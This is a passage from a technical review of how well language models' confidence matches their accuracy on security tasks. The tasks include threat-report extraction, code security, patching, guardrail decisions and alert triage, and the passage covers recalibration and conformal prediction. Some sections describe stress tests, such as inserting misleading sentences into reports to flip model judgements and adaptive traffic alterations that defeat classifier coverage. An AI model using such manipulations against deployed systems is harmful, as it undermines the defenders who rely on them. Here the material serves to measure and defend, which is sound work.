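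Further training on sample reports raised the campaign ECE from 0.25 to 0.48. Precision also fell from 72% to 58%, so lower accuracy alone could account for about 14 points of the 23-point increase in ECE. The other nine are harder to explain, because at 58% precision even 100% confidence in every answer gives an ECE of only 0.42. Either the model was underconfident in some of its answers, or the researchers calculated calibration from slightly different outcomes.

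The largest change was in generating CVEs. Without examples, only about 10% of the CVEs GPT-4o supplied were right, but the ECE was 0.15, so its average confidence was also low, at most about 25%. After further training, none of its CVEs were right and the ECE was 0.91, which means the training had raised its average confidence to about 91%.

The generation results after training come from very few cases. The data covers 86 attacker groups, so a 30% test split would contain about 26. GPT-4o's accuracy on goals, type and country after training is always a multiple of 4%, which fits a test set of 25 groups, where one answer changes accuracy by four points. The results without examples appear to cover all 86 groups, so part of the difference between the two sets of results may come from testing on different groups.

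### Scores that contradict each other

The last row of the table lists an ECE of 0.87 and a Brier score of 1.00, which is an impossible combination. A Brier score of 1.00 requires 100% confidence in every wrong answer and 0% in every right one. Each group of answers would then be as far as possible from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so the ECE would also be 1.00.

A similar check works for the other pairs. In a group of answers with the same confidence c and accuracy a, the Brier score is

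(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

For a given ECE, the overall Brier score can be at most 0.25 + 0.75 × ECE. It reaches this limit when some groups have a gap of 1 between confidence and accuracy and the others are right half the time at 50% confidence. Sorting the answers into ten equal-width bins raises the limit to about 0.30 + 0.70 × ECE. Five pairs have Brier scores above even the higher limit.

| Result | ECE | Published Brier score | Highest possible |
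|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting method of entry, no examples | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Extracting method of entry, examples | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Extracting method of entry, further training | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Generating CVEs, further training | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Generating method of entry, further training | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

All five can have lists as answers, so the two scores may treat partly correct lists differently. When the further-trained model generated methods of entry, its precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.09, meaning that everything it listed was right but it left out most of the correct items. If the Brier calculation counted every incomplete list as wrong and the ECE calculation gave partial credit, the two scores would differ in this way. This is only a guess, and checking it would require the raw answers.

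The lowest extraction ECE in the study, 0.13 for methods of entry, is one of the five doubtful figures. GPT-4o's other extraction ECEs without examples range from 0.16 to 0.28.

### Newer models on the same collection

In 2026, Qian tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol on the same collection of reports. The first two are low-cost models, and Qian included the third to see whether a flagship model would do better. Each model output a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every item it extracted.

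The models' average stated confidence was between 80% and a little over 90%, but only 5% to 32% of their answers matched the answer key. The expected calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and the flagship model did no better than the others (0.63 to 0.94). Results were worst for CVEs. More than 97% of the confidence scores were between 80 and 100, which left little room to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

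These errors look much worse than GPT-4o's, but they don't show that calibration has declined, because Mezzi and colleagues used token probabilities instead of stated confidence and scored answers less severely. In Qian's test set, the answer key lists at most two CVEs per report. GLM-5.3-Flash named about 15 per report, and Qian counted every CVE missing from the key as an error. About 99.7% of the CVEs counted as errors do appear in the reports. A model that states 90% confidence in such a CVE may be right that the report discusses it but wrong that the attackers used it in this campaign.

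Qian had two language models label a sample of 360 extracted items to measure how many errors came from the narrow answer key. In the sample, weighted to represent all the extractions, about 13% of the items matched the key. About 30% belonged to the incident and were correctly linked to it, whether or not the key listed them. If stated confidence averaged 85%, this broader standard would shrink the overconfidence gap from 72 percentage points to 55. Most of the errors remain under the broader standard because about two-thirds of the items were background mentions.

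Agreement among repeated answers was much better calibrated than stated confidence. For CVEs, its ECE was 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence. Since only about 6% of the CVEs were right, average agreement must have been around 25%, so many of the extra CVEs appeared in only one or two of the five runs. On general benchmarks, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that agreement was more informative than stated confidence, but it took about ten times as much compute.

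### Secure code in a single file

Part of the calibration error in Siddiq and colleagues' stated-confidence results on the 100 self-contained Python tasks comes from the mismatch described earlier. The models rated the code's security on the assumption that it worked, but the scoring also required the code to work.

Another of their experiments shows roughly how much this mismatch matters. They recalculated the ECE using only the programs that passed the functional tests, so that the score matched the question. They call this execution gating and present it as a way to reduce misplaced trust. The table's figures for average confidence and for the share of working programs that were secure are calculated from their other results.

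| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence, all programs | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| Secure, all programs | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Secure, working programs only | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| ECE, all programs | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| ECE, working programs only | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The ECE fell by 31% to 39%, so the mismatch seems to explain about a third of the measured error. Broken programs don't explain the rest. An ECE of 0.29 is still poor, and even Gemini's 0.15 is too high for a developer to take its percentages literally.

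Qwen's remaining error may come mostly from being far too confident about some programs and not confident enough about others, rather than from overconfidence overall. Its average confidence over all programs was 47%, and 44% of its working programs were secure. If its average confidence was about the same for working programs, it was overconfident by only about 3 percentage points overall, too little to explain an ECE of 0.29. If it was more confident about working programs, some overall overconfidence would remain.

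Gating also changes which programs the researchers judge. It removed 86% of Qwen's programs, leaving about 1,700 of 12,000, and these probably come from a minority of the 100 tasks. A cleaner test would be to keep every program and ask for the probability that it both passes the functional tests and resists attack.

The models were even less well calibrated about whether their code worked. ECE was 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini and about 0.77 for Qwen. Average confidence was above 90% for all three, but only 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked, 54% of Gemini's and 14% of Qwen's. Siddiq and colleagues suggest this is because a security flaw is often visible in the code, while a program can fail because of details not available to the model, such as a missing library. Strict tests may also contribute. In a later code repair experiment, many of GPT-4o-mini's programs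 failed because their output lacked a final line break.

### Patches in larger projects

Siddiq and colleagues also gave the models 125 tasks from AICGSecEval, a benchmark based on real projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. For each task, the model received a CVE description and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, and had to write a patch. A patch counted as secure if the project's tests passed and a known exploit no longer worked. The table compares these results with those for self-contained programs. Average confidence equals the secure share plus the overconfidence gap.

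| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, self-contained | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ECE, projects | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Secure, self-contained | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Secure, projects | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| Average confidence, self-contained | 54% | 24% | 26% |
| Average confidence, projects | 86% | 83% | 79% |
| False Trust rate at 0.8, self-contained | 17% | 10% | 9% |
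| False Trust rate at 0.8, projects | 83% | 70% | 74% |

The share of secure code hardly changed, so the higher ECE comes almost entirely from higher stated confidence. The type of task may have raised that confidence. In the projects, the models fixed a named vulnerability and were then asked whether the fix was secure. In the self-contained tasks, they wrote new code in situations where flaws are likely. A model that treats its fix as correct will state high confidence regardless of how many files the project has.

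GPT-4o-mini wrote insecure patches 83.6% of the time, and it gave nearly all of them at least 80% confidence (83.2% of all its patches). A rule that accepts patches at 80% confidence or higher would have accepted almost all the insecure ones.

Siddiq and colleagues attribute the worse calibration partly to patches that stop the project from compiling, which count as insecure whatever confidence the model stated. Without those patches, the ECE was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.52 for the other two models. They attribute the difference between these values and the ECE for all patches to the compilation failures, and the remaining increase over self-contained programs to the difficulty of working across files.

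The published split depends on which of the paper's figures are used. The paper has two sets of self-contained results, and the comparison above uses one while the split uses the other. The split also uses different ECE values for all project patches, 0.66, 0.89 and 0.60 instead of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.73. The table gives the share due to build failures, recalculated from the comparison's figures.

| Figures used | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
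|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 82% | 58% | 45% |
| Project ECE from the comparison | 85% | 42% | 68% |
| Project and self-contained ECE from the comparison | 69% | 35% | 44% |

Build failures are the larger part for GPT-4o-mini in every version of the figures, but for Gemini and Qwen this depends on which figures are used. Gemini's ECE of 0.89 is particularly odd because 11% of its patches are secure, so its average confidence would have to be about 100%. The researchers count patches that couldn't be merged into the project as build failures for Gemini and Qwen, so the two calculations may include different patches.

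The part attributed to work across files also includes the effects of every other difference between the benchmarks. For example, a patch can build and still fail the project's tests, and repairing old code differs from writing a new function. The programming language seems to matter less, since the project ECEs for Python alone are 0.77, 0.76 and 0.81, slightly higher than for all four languages together.

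### Hard tasks and high calibration error

Many of these calibration errors mainly reflect how hard the task was. If a model states about 90% confidence on every question, its ECE will be roughly 0.9 minus its accuracy.

| Study and task | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues: extracting group names | GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| Mezzi and colleagues: extracting campaigns | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
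| Mezzi and colleagues: type of group from memory | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Siddiq and colleagues: patches in projects | GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Qian: extracting CVEs | Two low-cost models | 0.06–0.07 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.90–1.01 |

Accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.86 and 1.03 in every row, even though the tasks, models and ways of obtaining confidence differ. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 11 models on general reasoning tasks, with the most overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on the easiest ones.

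The exceptions are more informative because they show confidence responding to difficulty. One is GPT-4o's low confidence when it generated CVEs from memory, with a sum of only 0.25. Another is Gemini's stated confidence in its self-contained programs, at 0.42 (0.17 + 0.25). A comparison of two models' ECEs should therefore include their accuracy and preferably use the same questions.

Scoring errors can raise ECE, just as hard questions can. Berriche and colleagues obtained two RedSage-Bench scores for Gemma-4, 45.7% and 86.6%. If the model's confidence were a constant 90%, those scores would give ECEs of 0.44 and 0.03.

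### Predicting how often other systems succeed

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports much lower calibration errors on a different kind of task, in which language models estimate how often AI agents succeed at security tasks. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates independently, see an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used only the first round for the calibration test, giving one model five expert roles, such as malware analyst, and averaging the five estimates.

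The researchers used three benchmarks. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that agents must find, exploit or patch. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, and CyberGym has 1,507 known vulnerabilities for which agents must write working exploits. The researchers withheld one agent's success rate and showed the model the other results, along with the agents' names and descriptions. The ECE and average error in the table are in percentage points.

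| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 ECE | GPT-5.1 average error | Claude Opus 4.1 ECE | Claude Opus 4.1 average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 1.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

The ECE is lower than the average error because opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. If a model predicts 35% for two agents and they achieve 30% and 40%, the average error is five percentage points but the ECE is zero.

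Lorenz and Fritz simulated perfectly calibrated estimates to see how large an expected calibration error (ECE) could arise by chance. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each success rate comes from only 40 tasks, every model's ECE was small enough to be due to chance. On CyberGym, chance would produce an ECE of at most about 0.6 points, and the models' ECEs were larger than that but still small.

These results are compatible with the much larger errors on threat reports and code. GPT-5.1 estimated another system's success rate from a list of comparable systems, whereas GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a single program it had written was secure. The list helps a great deal. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true rates on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Simply averaging the other agents' results gave an error of only 12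 to 20 points.

A success rate is also an average over many tasks, so even an accurate estimate of 40% doesn't show which 40 of 100 tasks the agent will solve. An analyst with a single answer needs to know whether that answer is right.

The study includes one measure of how certain the models were about their answers. The models gave a range of plausible values with each estimate, and the true rate fell inside that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The models hadn't been told what share of true values the ranges should contain, so this isn't a calibration error in the strict sense. Still, the ranges were often too narrow, although the estimates were good on average.

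### Whether confidence falls when answers are unstable

All these studies measure calibration on one version of each question. A model could have a low ECE and still give no warning that a small rewording would change its answer. Testing for this requires confidence figures and altered questions in the same experiment:

1. Ask each question once and save the answer and its confidence.
2. Ask a checked paraphrase, or make another alteration that keeps the right answer the same, and save both again.
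3. Repeat the original question to find out how many answers change without any alteration.
4. Compare the original confidence on questions whose answers changed with the confidence on those whose answers didn't.

Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, and a paraphrase changes 40 of each model's answers.

| Confidence in the original answer | Questions | Answers changed, model A | Answers changed, model B |
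|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 12 (10%) | 24 (20%) |
| 0.7 | 50 | 14 (28%) | 10 (20%) |
| 0.5 | 30 | 14 (47%) | 6 (20%) |

Models A and B both have a flip rate of 20%, and they could also have the same accuracy and ECE. But model A tends to be less confident in its unstable answers, so its confidence can help users identify them. Its AUROC for separating stable answers from unstable ones is 0.71, while model B's is 0.50, which is no better than chance. Because only 40 answers changed, the 95% interval for model A's AUROC is wide, from about 0.61 to 0.81.

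If a question has one right answer, a model that changes its answer after a paraphrase is wrong at least once, so its accuracy over the two versions is at most 50%, as in the opening example. Some overconfidence can therefore be detected without an answer key. Model B's average confidence on the questions where its answer changed was 79%. If it was equally confident after the paraphrase, it was overconfident on those questions by at least 29 percentage points.

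How confidence is obtained affects how to interpret the result. Agreement among repeated answers measures instability, so it should predict at least some changes in the answer almost by definition. Token probabilities should also be fairly informative for multiple-choice questions, because a small change can reverse a near-tie between two options. Stated confidence has no such direct link to instability, so it is the most interesting case to test.

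Question difficulty also affects this comparison, because models may be both less confident and less stable on hard questions. Repeating the comparison with only the questions that the model first answered correctly shows whether confidence can be used to identify correct answers that the model is likely to change.

Comparing the ECE before and after the alteration doesn't show whether the model's confidence fell on the questions whose answers changed. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) made this comparison on general question sets, using inputs altered to mislead the model. It notes that an attack can appear to improve the ECE of an overconfident model such as Llama-3 simply by lowering its confidence.

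The closest security experiment is Qian's. For 45 answers that the models had given with high confidence, Qian added to the report a sentence that misattributed the facts. This changed the models' judgement in 95.6% to 100% of cases, or at least 43 of the 45. High confidence clearly didn't mean that an answer would stay the same when the model read a conflicting statement. But too few answers stayed the same to allow a useful comparison with those that changed. The false sentence is also new evidence, and a human reader with no other source might change their mind as well.

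In a milder version, Qian added a sentence saying that an invented vulnerability had nothing to do with the incident. The right answer is clearly unchanged, yet the models linked the vulnerability to the incident in up to 26.7% of cases (12 of 45, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 41%). An alteration with this kind of flip rate suits the joint test much better, because it leaves enough flipped and unflipped answers to compare. A few hundred targets, with a range of confidence levels instead of only high ones, would be enough for a useful comparison.

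Mezzi and colleagues had both repeated runs and confidence figures for GPT-4o, but they reported consistency and calibration separately. Comparing the two for each report would show whether GPT-4o was less confident about the answers that changed between runs.

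## Correcting confidence and deciding which answers to check

If a model's answers at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, a team that knows this can treat each one as 70% likely to be right. This correction is called recalibration. The team can then decide whether a person should check an answer by considering the corrected figure, the effort of checking, and the harm an error could cause.

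### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration requires a set of the model's answers with known outcomes. Three standard methods use these answers to learn a rule that turns an old confidence figure into a new one. The first two work on the log-odds of the confidence p,

z = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number T and converts the result back into a confidence:

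new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

If T is above 1, every confidence figure moves towards 0.5. To find T, a program tries many values and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the new confidence if the answer is right and 1 minus the new confidence if it is wrong. Unlike sampling temperature, this T is applied after the model has answered, so it can't change the answer.

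**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

Here a does the same job as 1/T, and b shifts all the figures up or down.

**Isotonic regression** has no formula. Its only requirement is that a higher old confidence never leads to a lower new one:

1. Group the answers by confidence, from lowest to highest, and calculate each group's accuracy.
2. If a group is less accurate than the one below it, merge the two and recalculate.
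3. Repeat until accuracy never falls from one group to the next, then use each group's accuracy as its new confidence.

The table applies the methods to the earlier example of 100 answers at three confidence levels.

| Old confidence | Accuracy | Temperature scaling (T = 2.54) | Platt scaling (a = 0.30, b = 0.18) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
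| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Each method lowers the ECE from 0.14 to 0.02 or less, but only on the answers used to fit it. The error will usually be larger on new answers.

Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, because the log-odds there are 0, and it can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. This is a serious limitation on hard security tasks. About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's self-contained programs were secure, but even a very large T would only lower its average confidence from about 60% to 50%. Platt scaling can lower it further with a negative b, and isotonic regression can lower it to match the observed share of secure programs.

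Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the three methods but also the most sensitive to noise. If only 15 of the 30 answers at 0.7 had been right, they would have been less accurate (50%) than the answers at 0.5 (55%). Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give all 50 answers a confidence of 0.52, even though the reversal could easily be due to chance. With only a few hundred answers, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

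### Why the ranking stays the same

Temperature scaling can't improve a poor ranking because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC in the example stays at 0.57. Platt scaling also keeps the order as long as a is positive, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers. When the evaluator applies temperature scaling to the probabilities of three or more options, however, the order of two questions can change, but the method isn't designed to improve the ranking.

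Recalibration helps little when the original confidence scores barely vary, as in Qian's tests on threat reports. Recalibrating there would give nearly every CVE a confidence of about 6%, the share that matched the answer key, so an analyst still wouldn't know which one to check first.

Improving the ranking requires new information. To recalibrate the models' confidence in the security of their Python programs, Siddiq and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the log-odds of the original confidence and to counts of 16 risky code patterns, such as calls to `eval` or `os.system`. The counts add information, so two programs with the same original confidence can get different recalibrated confidence. The researchers don't report how well the recalibrated confidence separates secure programs from insecure ones.

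### Separate tasks for fitting and testing

An evaluator has to test the correction on answers that weren't used to fit it. Siddiq and colleagues fitted theirs on 50 of the 100 programming tasks and tested it on the other 50, which gave 6,000 test programs per model. Splitting by program instead would have put programs for the same task in both the fitting and test sets. Since these programs usually have the same outcome, the correction could have been fitted to the results of particular tasks, and the test could have overstated how well it works.

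The test tasks may have influenced the correction despite the split, because the risky patterns came from vulnerable code in the same benchmark and the researchers may have searched all 100 tasks for them.

In other security tasks, items whose answers succeed or fail as a group belong on the same side of the split between fitting and testing data. For fact extraction, this means keeping all reports on one campaign together. For code, it means keeping together all functions from one project, including patched versions. For questions about CVEs, fitting the correction on older CVEs and testing it on newer ones comes closest to how a team will use it.

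### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a check costs 1 and always finds and corrects an error, while an undetected error costs 8. Accepting an answer that has a probability p of being right costs 8(1 − p) on average. A check is cheaper when

8(1 − p) > 1, which means p < 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

More generally, if a check costs c and an undetected error costs L, the threshold is 1 − c/L.

In the example, a team that trusts the stated confidence of 0.9 accepts those 50 answers without checking them, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.875. But 15 of the answers are wrong, so the total loss is 15 × 8 = 120, compared with 50 for checking them all. Recalibration lowers the confidence in these answers to 0.70, so the team checks them.

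The other 50 answers are below the threshold with or without the correction, so the team should now check all 100, at a cost of 100. The cost would be 170 using the uncorrected figures and 288 with no checks, but the confidence figures no longer save any work. They help only if an error costs between about 2.2 and 3.3 times as much as a check. Below that range, accepting every answer costs least, and above it, checking every answer does. Even at the best point in the range, following the figures saves only about 8%. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the team would need only 36 checks.

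Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 80% of them, a check prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 8(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 0.844. When there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the team should start with the answers that have the largest expected losses, which may not be the least confident ones. For example, a 90%-confidence answer about a public server, where an error would cause a loss of 40, has an expected loss of 4, while a 60%-confidence answer about a test machine, where an error would cause a loss of 5, has an expected loss of 2.

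### Accepting the safest decisions

When costs are hard to estimate, a team can choose an error rate it will tolerate and accept only as many answers as that rate allows. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tried this with guardrails, which are filters that flag harmful prompts and attempts to manipulate a model. Privacy rules may forbid people from reading the prompts, so it used a second model to estimate the probability that each guardrail decision was right.

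The experiments used three guardrails and 13 datasets. Each dataset in turn served as the test set, and the second model was trained only on the other 12, so the test data always came from an unfamiliar source. The table shows the range across the three guardrails, using the best second model for each.

| Decisions accepted | Errors among accepted decisions |
|---|---|
| All | 33% to 44% |
| 37.5% to 52.0% | 15% |
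| 23.8% to 36.1% | At most 10% |

Reducing errors to 10% would require sending roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all decisions elsewhere. Faulkner and colleagues suggest using a stronger automated check where the privacy rules permit it.

The second models ranked decisions better than they estimated probabilities. After further training for the task, Phi-4 had an average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on unfamiliar datasets, but its ECE was 0.21 to 0.23. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore not guarantee an error rate of 10%. The published error rates may also be somewhat too low, because they come from curves drawn on the test data, whereas a service has to fix its threshold before it sees the outcomes.

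Part of the benefit may come from a better model redoing the guardrail's work. The guardrail's decision is yes or no, so calling it wrong amounts to making the opposite decision. The guardrail Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4, given ten examples, correctly judged 84% of its decisions as right or wrong. Reversing the decisions that GPT-5.4 rejected would give a filter with 84% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 might do as well by classifying the prompts directly.

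### Alert triage with conventional detectors

In alert triage, an analyst or a program closes each alert or passes it on for investigation. Many systems that score alerts are conventional classifiers rather than language models. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses two such classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic. It recalibrates a logistic regression with Platt scaling and a random forest with isotonic regression.

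The loss is set at 10 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing the alert has an expected loss of 10p and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Escalating therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/11, or about 0.091. This assumes that investigating a real attack adds no loss. If every investigation adds a loss of 1, the threshold is 1/10. The table shows the results of three escalation rules.

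| Escalate if the probability of attack is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, logistic regression | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| 0.7, logistic regression | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| 0.091 after recalibration, logistic regression | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| 0.5, random forest | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| 0.7, random forest | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
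| 0.091 after recalibration, random forest | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the 0.5 rule, the cost fell by a factor of about 6 for the logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, less than the "orders of magnitude" in the abstract. The comparison also changes both the threshold and the calibration, and lowering the threshold to 0.091 without recalibration might have saved nearly as much. Escalating every alert would be another useful comparison, as it misses nothing and has a cost of 1 per harmless alert.

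Chowdhury and Tanvir included a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the 0.091 threshold. The rule never has any effect, because they define high uncertainty as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and alerts in that range are already escalated. The 0.7 rule assumes that analysts act only on high confidence, but no analysts took part in the study, so this assumption is untested.

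### Alert triage with language models

A language model can search the logs before it decides what to do with an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. It compared five common ways of organising the model's work, such as a single pass, a majority vote over three investigations, and a review of the model's own decision. The five methods missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts and sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of alerts to analysts.

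The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. One collects evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The single pass, the best of the five, sent about 135 alerts to analysts and missed 91 attack alerts. At the earlier costs of 1 per check and 8 per error, its total cost was 863. AIDA sent 230 and missed 7, for a total of 286. Checking every alert would cost 1,247, which would be less than AIDA's total only if each missed alert cost more than about 145 checks.

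These results probably overstate how well AIDA would do elsewhere, because the attack alerts in this sample are easy to tell apart from the harmless ones. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, although nobody could have known this in advance. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about attackers gaining higher privileges. In a second scenario with 337 alerts and a different mix of attacks, it still found 95% of the attack alerts.

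AIDA bases its final decision on the evidence rather than on a confidence threshold. In one published case, the first role was 95% confident that a harmless email login was an attack, and the last role correctly overruled it. The challenger also scores how strongly it disagrees. That score was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the final decision overturned the proposal, and at most 0.2 in all other cases. But all seven missed attack alerts had low scores, so sending high-scoring cases to analysts would not have caught any of them.

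Whether the search found any log entries may be a better basis for deferral. When the five common approaches found none, they dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts, so 18% of those dismissals were wrong. About 9% of their other dismissals were wrong. If one error counts as much as 8 checks, a dismissal is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds 12.5%. A team could therefore send dismissals made without any log entries to an analyst and accept the rest, without using the model's confidence.

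### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives the analyst a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The usual version works like this for a model that assigns a probability to each label:

1. Take n examples with known labels that the model did not learn from. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability of the right label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
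3. For a new input, return every label whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples, the threshold is the 95th score. If that score is 0.92, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.08. A network connection with probabilities of 0.70 for denial of service, 0.22 for probing and 0.05 for harmless traffic would get the first two labels. A team could accept sets with a single label and send the rest to a person.

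The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. It requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The new example's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being in the first 95. This guarantee is an average over all inputs, and the rate for an individual class can be much lower.

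*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested this on language models trained to classify network traffic. The main model was LLaMA3-8B, with five possible labels and a target of 95%. Li set one threshold on ordinary traffic, then randomly altered the features that a sender controls, such as packet counts. Li set a second threshold on examples altered in the same way. The table shows results for the smaller of two alteration sizes.

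| Dataset | Right label ranked first | Coverage with the ordinary threshold | Coverage with the new threshold | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 92% | 85% | 95% | Close to 1 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 15% | 9% | 97% | Usually several |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 32% | 39% | 95% | 4.2 |

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right label. The new threshold restored coverage on all three datasets, but the sets remained useful only on HIKARI. Sets that average 4.2 of 5 labels rule out less than one label on average. Moving the threshold, like recalibration, can't fix a poor ranking.

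With the new threshold, overall coverage was near 95%, but coverage for some rare classes was as low as 48% to 60%. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest coverage for any class to 98% on HIKARI and 94% on CIC-IDS-2018, but also made the sets larger on HIKARI.

### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who tries several versions of the same traffic and keeps the most misleading one breaks the exchangeability assumption. If each version had an independent 5% chance of producing a prediction set that omits the correct label, the chance that at least one of 20 did so would be 64%. In practice the versions resemble each other, so the effect is smaller.

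Li simulated such an attacker on CIC-IDS-2018. The attacker tried 20 random alterations of each connection and kept the one that most lowered the probability the model gave to the right label. Coverage fell from the 95% target to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B, even with the threshold that had worked against random alterations. When the attacker used a different model to choose the alterations, coverage stayed near 95%.

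As a stronger defence, Li trained models only on features that the simulated attacker couldn't change. On RT-IoT2022, the attack lowered coverage from about 95% to below 1% for models that used all features, but had no effect on models that used the restricted set. Restricting the features lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%.

This defence depends on attackers being unable to change the protected features. For RT-IoT2022, those features include the duration of a connection and the number of packets the other side sends back. A real attacker could probably change both, by pausing or by sending requests that provoke more replies. The simulated attack never altered these features, so the perfect result was guaranteed.

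Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. An evaluator could use conformal prediction to return a short list of CVEs from each threat report, but a threshold set on one vendor's reports may not give the target coverage on another's.

### Finding doubtful answers and fixing them

Low confidence can show that an answer needs attention, but the model may be unable to correct the answer. Siddiq and colleagues tested this on the 6,000 programs per model from their 50 test tasks. Whenever the recalibrated confidence in a program's security was below 0.5, they asked the model to fix the program, up to three times.

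| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs that became secure | 1.02% | 0% | 2.39% |
| Working programs that stopped working | 69% | 7% | 70% |
| Secure programs before repair | 6.9% | 15.5% | 5.8% |
| Secure programs after repair | 3.7% | 15.5% | 2.4% |

The repairs left two of the three models with fewer secure programs than they started with; GPT-4o-mini had about 190 fewer. No model fixed a flaw that required replacing an unsafe function, such as Python's `pickle`, with a safe one. Instead, the models tended to keep the unsafe call and add superficial checks around it.

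Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the repair step was the problem and that the confidence figures correctly identified risky programs. The first conclusion is clear, but the second is less certain because at most 15.5% of any model's programs were secure. Calibrated figures would therefore be below 0.5 for most programs even if they were no higher for secure programs than for insecure ones.

In further tests, the researchers told the models that they could replace unsafe functions even if this broke compatibility. GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of the vulnerabilities, but only 4.6% of its programs were both secure and working. When given examples of secure code, the models removed 61% to 65% of the vulnerabilities, but at most 3.3% of the programs were both secure and working. Some vulnerabilities may have counted as removed because the program no longer ran, since an attack on a broken program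 usually fails.

The same problem appeared in the alert study when a model reviewed its own decisions. One of the five approaches corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In AIDA, a separate role made the final decision, and all 31 of its changes were corrections. When Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA without this role on 300 alerts, false alarms rose from one to nine.

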